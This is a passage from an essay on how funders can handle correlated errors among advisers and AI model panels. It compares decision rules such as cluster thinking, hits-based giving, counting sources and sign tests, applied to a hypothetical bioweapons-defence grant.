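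The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, almost the same as its best member. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached 94%. Questions that were hard for every model explained only a small part of the gap. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent ones. They were much more reliable when unanimous than when divided, so their agreement was informative, but far less than it appeared.

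Kohli's results suggest that using models from different companies, or asking them to reason step by step before answering, does not necessarily make a panel more independent. The three most similar pairs of models each came from two different companies. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors more similar, perhaps because they followed the same faulty reasoning. A foundation that consults three companies' models and reads their detailed explanations could easily mistake shared reasoning for three independent judgements.

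Groups of people did better, with an effective number between 4 and 5.8, about twice that of the models. But Kohli estimated this by drawing ten answers per question from the pooled human responses, without tracking individuals across questions. That method can miss errors that two people consistently share. Some of the questions were also ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most of the annotators wasn't always clearly wrong.

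Other work supports this, with some exceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the vote overruled a correct dissenting answer on about 14% of them.

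By contrast, the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, beat each of its members. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different instructions, were together worth about 2.6 independent votes. Such a panel can still be better than a single judge, but it shouldn't get the credit that 21 independent judges would deserve.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic are confident in the wrong answers they share. On 46 difficult science questions, the shared wrong answers were often ones that each model gave consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample was small and the statistical evidence weak, so this only hints that a confident second opinion from another company's model can repeat the first model's error.

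Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies, and all the tests used questions with accepted answers. None measured how models judge whether a safety grant will do harm. That question has no answer key, so a shared error would be harder to notice. If the foundation's experts, its staff and the applicant all use AI models to look for flaws in a proposal, they could all miss the same flaw and take each other's silence as reassurance.

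### What outsiders add

A foundation worried about shared errors could consult people outside the field. Their views are more independent, but they usually know less. The formula for averages gives a rough idea of when the gain in independence outweighs the loss of knowledge.

When the twenty advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically wrong by 7.2 units, and adding twenty more advisers like them hardly changes this. Adding one independent outsider can help more, even if the outsider is less accurate than each insider. If the outsider's estimates are typically wrong by 14 units, compared with 10 for each insider, giving the outsider about a fifth of the total weight reduces the typical error to 6.4. If the outsider's estimates are typically wrong by 30 units, the error falls only to about 7.0, and only if the foundation gives them much less weight.

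Forecasts of human-level AI from the period of the FAR.AI interviews show how much the answer can depend on which group is asked. A survey of 1,714 people by the research group AI Impacts had a median forecast of 2047, while the medians on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, were 2031 and 2032. Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions. Someone who consulted only the two sites might have taken their close agreement as confirmation, although people who use one site can easily read the other.

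The larger survey wasn't necessarily more accurate. Its participants may have been less exposed to the safety field's assumptions, but many may also have thought less about the question. A foundation that always preferred outsiders would ignore whatever the insiders had learned, including any discovery that hadn't yet spread beyond their field.

The opposite mistake is to ignore outsiders because they disagree. A commenter on the timelines post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, his doubts about rapid progress may make people there even more confident of it. The commenter also thought the field had neglected whole disciplines that might bear on how fast AI will develop, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. People who reject the same critics for the same reason share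 a judgement just as much as people who follow the same leaders.

Outsiders can share sources too. Ten economists who have read the same newspaper article about AI are independent of the safety field, but not of one another, and they may all be ignorant of the same important fact. For the bioweapons grant, a public health official could give the foundation a fairly independent opinion on whether the research would make an attack less likely, but probably knows little about whether solving the problem would lead companies to deploy their models sooner. The people who do know are mostly insiders, and some work for those companies.

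## Decision rules that try to keep the protection without the bias

A foundation that needs insiders' knowledge has to accept some of their shared errors, but it can still choose how to use their advice. Karnofsky and others have proposed rules meant to prevent a single flawed argument from determining the whole decision, while still allowing a single argument to do so in the rare cases when it should. Each rule reduces one kind of mistake but makes another more likely.

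### Exploring in one style and choosing in the other

Karnofsky proposed switching styles of thinking partway through an investigation. While staff explore a question, they build explicit models, follow strange arguments to their conclusions and set aside what experts think. Once they know their options, they choose between them by cluster thinking.

He based this partly on how people learn. In the GiveWell essay he wrote that people who rely on explicit models often ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers tend to start with reasonable beliefs but improve less with study. GiveWell's staff often felt they should apologise to interviewees in advance for how naive their questions would seem. Karnofsky also thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably been more useful for provoking debate than for ranking charities.

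This division of labour makes a foundation more likely to hear unusual arguments, but it does little for those the foundation has heard and still finds uncertain. Staff exploring the bioweapons grant would come across Wei Dai's argument and model it carefully, but if they still found it uncertain when they had to choose, they would cap its weight as before.

Karnofsky therefore also recommended limited bets on novel ideas, even ones that cluster thinking would reject. Openly backing a flawed idea, so that other people criticise and improve it, can be worthwhile even when quietly acting on it may do more harm than good. He recommended such a bet only if it would help to test, refine and spread the idea and would not get in the way of a more promising bet.

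His example was GiveWell itself, whose recommendations in 2006 and 2007 relied on over-optimistic estimates of the cost of saving a life. Following them did less good than it seemed to, but donors who did so also helped GiveWell gain influence while its research was improving. By the same reasoning, someone can promote Peter Singer's argument for giving much more to charity without giving as much as it literally requires.

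The foundation could make a limited bet on Dai's argument by paying a researcher to find out whether AI companies have released models sooner when someone solved a safety problem. That would be cheap, and the answer would be useful whether or not they had. Other bets limit the money spent but not the possible harm. Karnofsky counted an idea's growing influence as a benefit, but a small grant that spreads a persuasive and mistaken idea about AI could do a lot of damage. The evidence for limited bets is also thin, because it rests on one success, GiveWell, as described by its co-founder.

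### Accepting failure in the hope of a hit

Two years later, in *Hits-based giving* (2016), Karnofsky defended much bolder bets. He explained why Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good that philanthropy does, much as a few companies earn most of a venture capital fund's profits.

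Several of Karnofsky's principles are nearly the opposite of cluster thinking. A funder looking for hits does not insist on strong evidence or defer to experts. It also does not seek consensus, because a compromise between many people is usually reasonable but rarely extraordinary. Karnofsky wanted the best-informed staff member in each area to make most decisions. He still thought it would be a bad sign if no expert agreed with the funder, and he ruled out deception and coercion.

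Hits-based giving makes a funder less likely to miss a good project because it looks strange. It works best when the worst a grant can do is waste money. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants that cost 1 unit each. Ninety achieve nothing and ten are worth 20 units each, so the portfolio is worth 100 units after subtracting its cost. If one of the 90 failures also does 150 units of harm, the total falls to −50. The comparison with venture capital fails here because an investor can lose no more than the stake, while a grant can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

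Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy, deals with this by requiring that a grant's worst case be acceptable. That should rule out the most dangerous grants if staff have thought of the danger and find it plausible. Before they read Dai, the foundation's staff would probably have said that the worst the bioweapons grant could do was waste money. Karnofsky also warned that a funder who looks for neglected projects may collect the ones that other funders turned down for good reasons. A funder who doesn't require consensus is less likely to notice those reasons.

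The historical evidence consists mostly of famous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that people credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded the research that led to the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky pointed out that such examples show how large an effect philanthropy can have, not whether the effect was good. Coefficient Giving adds its own successes, such as campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also lists disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives and pandemic proposals that governments mostly did not fund. All of these disappointing grants achieved too little and none did harm, so Coefficient Giving has either avoided harmful grants or not recognised them.

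In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study of the question. Neither statement of the policy compares a hits-based portfolio with a more cautious one.

### Letting an objection start an investigation

When a critic predicts a large harm, a foundation can investigate the prediction before it weighs any votes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the GiveWell essay, likened this to checking a calculation whose answer looks wrong. Nick Beckstead added that when two important perspectives disagree, we can often learn something about one of them or about how to apply it. People miss that opportunity if they rely on a single perspective or simply add several together. Karnofsky agreed that re-examining the models can be very useful. He also noted that people commonly handle disagreement by discarding the outliers, which for the foundation would mean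 discarding Dai's view.

The best evidence that such scrutiny changes decisions comes from GiveWell. In 2023 it looked for flaws in its own case for its four top charities, an exercise called red teaming, and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) reports that in 2024 the follow-up work led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that it would have made, out of a total of about $340 million. Most of the change came from checking several sources for how many people a disease kills. For example, GiveWell found that its usual source had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and directed over $29 million there.

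So scrutiny released more money than it stopped, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears it only slows things down. It also showed that a large error need not change funding decisions. GiveWell had underestimated how many children would get mosquito nets from other sources, and correcting this lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of the net campaigns by 20–25% but did not change any grants.

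However, these figures are GiveWell's own rough estimates of how many decisions changed, and they do not show that the new decisions turned out better. Most of the corrections concerned how much good a programme does rather than whether it does good or harm. The closest to a sign error was evidence that a newer type of net might increase malaria in places that use certain indoor insecticides. GiveWell could compare its figures with surveys and other estimates of death rates, but nobody keeps statistics on whether safety research leads to earlier AI deployment.

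AI models may make objections easier to find. GiveWell used them to criticise its research in six areas, and *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports several useful results. One was that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell had credited to mosquito nets. A foundation would still need human critics, since different models often make the same mistakes.

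The losses from delaying a decision to investigate can exceed the benefits of investigating. In the earlier example of 100 grants, reviews are right four times in five. Suppose each month of delay also takes 1 unit from every grant the foundation eventually makes. If 10% of such objections are sound, a one-month review gives a total of +266, compared with −1,000 from making every grant. If only 2% are sound, a one-month review gives about +629, slightly more than the +600 from making every grant immediately. A two-month review gives only about +550, so the foundation would do better to ignore the objections.

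The other danger is that any one critic can block any project. In the earlier example, five fallible critics, each with a veto, together blocked 41% of good projects. If an objection leads to a review instead of a veto, and the review clears four out of five of the good projects it considers, the foundation loses only about 8% of good projects. The reviews still delay all 41%, and a rival could wear a project down with repeated objections.

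A foundation could limit this by setting a deadline for each review and reopening the question only for new evidence. It could also ask critics to explain how the harm would happen and what finding would change their minds. But that requirement would exclude some of the most important warnings if Dai is right that the most neglected AI problems are hard to explain. To avoid this, the foundation could let a staff member sponsor an objection that nobody can yet state precisely.

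### Counting sources instead of voices

Staff count sources by writing down what each favourable opinion is based on and treating opinions with the same basis as roughly one. An animal welfare worker gives an example in *how one clueless layman makes decisions in animal welfare*. Support for stunning shrimp before slaughter seemed to come from the confidence of one charity, the Shrimp Welfare Project, rather than from independent judgements by people in the field. The worker now tries to say so whenever a belief depends on trusting one particular source.

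In the comments on his essay, Karnofsky suggested the more exact method of measuring how the errors of different models vary together, but that requires a long record of past errors. A list of sources is a crude substitute that anyone can make.

The foundation risks discounting people who did independent work. Suppose two experts rely on the same report, but one of them spent a month checking its data. Counting them as one source ignores that check. To avoid this, the foundation can ask what each expert would have noticed if the report had been wrong. The expert who checked the data might have found the mistake, while the other would have repeated it.

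Friendship is a poor guide to whether people's opinions share a source. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky described living with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism and whose opinions he valued highly. He thought refusing their advice could mean missing some of the best projects, so he preferred to disclose the relationships and look hard for opposing views. A foundation that counts sources can still listen to friends, but it doesn't give five votes to five friends who learned the same argument from each other.

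Collecting written judgements before a meeting prevents a different mistake, in which advisers agree because they heard one another speak. It can't remove errors they already had. Advisers need to talk to correct each other, so the foundation can collect their estimates again after the discussion and keep both sets. The early scores are worth keeping because, in the medical grant experiments, other people's low scores swayed reviewers more than high ones did. Those experiments did not test whether independent scoring picks better projects.

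GiveWell's results support consulting a second, independent source. For example, two respected estimates of maternal deaths in Nigeria differed by a factor of about three. But the results do not show whether discounting repeated sources improves decisions.

### Testing the sign under every reasonable estimate

A stricter rule, from DiGiovanni's *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* (2025), is that a donor supports an intervention only if its expected value is positive under every reasonable distribution.

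DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for better treatment of farmed chickens. The reform might relieve 5% to 30% of each chicken's suffering. It would also make chicken and eggs more expensive, so some people would eat more fish and shrimp. For every year of chicken suffering the reform affects, this shift might add 0.5% to 25% of a year of suffering among farmed fish and shrimp. The best case is a net reduction in suffering of 29.5% and the worst is an increase of 20%, so the campaign fails the test.

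Someone who considered every combination in these ranges equally likely would expect the campaign to reduce suffering by about 5% on net, with roughly a two-thirds chance of any net reduction. They would probably support it. DiGiovanni would object that treating the combinations as equally likely is itself arbitrary.

Before testing anything, the donor has to decide which effects to include. DiGiovanni includes only those he considers robust enough to affect the decision, such as the extra pain to fish if workers often botch the stunning. He leaves out the possibility that humane slaughter will make people complacent and lead to the mistreatment of digital minds in the far future, because one can just as easily imagine it having the opposite effect. He warns against assuming that harmful side effects are always more speculative than intended benefits. Unlike a cluster thinker, he gives common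 sense no special weight, because he sees no reason to expect it to anticipate effects that nobody has thought of.

It is hard to find a large AI intervention that would pass. DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), the third post in his series on unawareness, describes two ways to fail. Preventing an outcome such as a takeover by rogue AI might not improve the future as a whole, and an intervention meant to prevent it might make it more likely. In one set of his guesses, AI control research lowers the chance of a future run by rogue AI by half a percentage point and is worth +0.0005 on his scale. In another, the research raises that chance by half a percentage point, perhaps because companies become complacent, and is worth −0.0045.

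More projects would pass if the donor cared only about the next few decades. The licensing law would still fail, because reasonable estimates of the chance of losing control of AI differ so widely. Better defences against biological attacks look more promising, since they would save lives however an outbreak started, but they could also make a company more willing to release a dangerous model. DiGiovanni favours interventions that work quickly and simply, give feedback on the results that matter, and let the donor change course. A large AI intervention will seldom meet these criteria, because it usually works by changing what many companies, voters or officials do.

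When an intervention fails the test, DiGiovanni holds that the donor has no impartial reason to prefer either the intervention or doing nothing. Blocking someone else's project can fail the test too, because on some reasonable estimates that project would have done a great deal of good.

The test reduces the risk of acting on a best guess when a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. But it also means that one pessimistic estimate is enough to rule out almost anything, and new evidence can make this problem worse. *How one clueless layman makes decisions in animal welfare* describes the problem for a closely related rule. In its example, seven decent papers find that better water helps farmed shrimp, and then an eighth suggests that it may be somewhat harmful. A donor following the rule now has to reject the intervention, although most of the evidence still supports it.

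The worker uses a more lenient test with four scenarios, which cover the possible combinations of yes-or-no answers to whether the most extreme pain matters far more than anything else and whether invertebrates can suffer significantly. An intervention passes if it looks very good in at least one scenario and is unlikely to be very harmful in any other. The worker has used the procedure for important decisions, but wrote the post in about a day and expected it to have many flaws. Neither DiGiovanni nor the worker offers evidence that donors who use such tests get better results.

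### The bioweapons grant under three rules

These rules give different answers about the same grant. As before, the research does 10 units of good, but it also does 200 units of harm if Dai's argument is correct. The foundation's best guess is a 10% chance that the argument is correct, but staff think anything from 2% to 10% is reasonable. The grant breaks even if the chance is 5%.

If serious objections trigger a review, the foundation waits. The possible harm is 20 times the benefit, and part of the reasonable range is above the break-even point.

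If the foundation counts sources instead of perspectives, the expert advice, the cost estimate and the track record count as one source because they all come from the same people. Common sense is the second source. Suppose each favourable perspective or source adds 2 units and Dai's argument, with its weight capped, subtracts 3. Counting sources lowers the score from +5 to +1, so the foundation still makes the grant. If the cap were 5, counting sources would lower the score from +3 to −1 and the foundation would refuse.

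The grant fails the sign test because it is worth +6 if the argument has a 2% chance of being correct and −10 if the chance is 10%. If staff decided that the effect on deployment was too speculative to include, the grant would be worth +10 and would pass. Leaving it out would be hard to defend, because the benefit also depends on how companies behave. The research prevents attacks only if companies use it.

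| Rule | Decision about the grant | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster thinking | Make it | A higher cap on Dai's argument |
| Objections trigger a review | Wait for the result | A long or unreliable review |
| Count sources | Make it, with less confidence | A higher cap, or proof that the experts had separate evidence |
| Test the sign | No impartial reason to make it or refuse it | A narrower range, or leaving out the effect on deployment |

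The rules work better together. If a reviewer who is right four times in five rejects Dai's argument, the range of reasonable estimates falls from 2–10% to about 0.5–3%, and the grant passes the sign test. If the reviewer upholds the argument, the range rises to about 8–31%, and the grant is harmful on every reasonable estimate. A review is less able to settle the matter when people's initial estimates are further apart. Someone who began at 0.5% would move only to about 2% if the reviewer upheld the argument, and would still favour the grant. Counting sources can also help the foundation choose a reviewer, who should not be one of the experts behind the original recommendation.

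### Preferring steps that can be undone

Other common advice is to choose reversible steps. Bostrom suggested this to people who suspect they are missing a crucial consideration. Similarly, DiGiovanni mentions saving resources until the situation is clearer as an option that might survive his argument, and the animal welfare worker is especially careful about campaigns on highly contentious policies.

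The foundation could pay for the first six months of the bioweapons research and then decide whether to continue. If it finds a reason to stop early enough, it loses only part of the money, but it can't take back published results. If Dai is right, the harm comes from solving the research problem, so funding in instalments helps only if the foundation learns enough to stop before the researchers succeed. Small grants can also add up to a large commitment as researchers change careers and other funders join in.

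Stopping a programme can also have drawbacks. One of GiveWell's top charities, New Incentives, pays families in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. When GiveWell accounted for what happens after the payments end, its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness in new states fell by 10–30%. Policy steps can be even harder to reverse because, as Karnofsky pointed out, someone else may be making the later decision.

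Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the research takes two years and companies will deploy the dangerous models in three, the foundation can wait for one year. Waiting longer amounts to a refusal, because the research would finish after the models are deployed.

Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but in between it can hover only until its fuel runs out. On this view, people can't avoid risk by leaving things as they are, because things are already changing.

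The foundation therefore has to compare what it could lose by acting with what it could lose by waiting. Making the grant causes a net 190 units of harm that it can't undo if Dai is right, while refusing loses 10 units of benefit if Dai is wrong. That difference favours a short review here, but for a grant that might prevent an attack next month, waiting could easily be riskier.

Reversible steps are most useful to funders who can find out what their grants achieved. When GiveWell reviewed a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, it found that the programme had been much less cost-effective than expected, partly because more children were getting supplements through routine health care. A funder can use such a finding to decide whether to renew. Nobody can yet check in the same way whether a safety grant led to earlier AI deployment, so a foundation that pays in instalments may know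 no more about that effect at each renewal than it did at the start.
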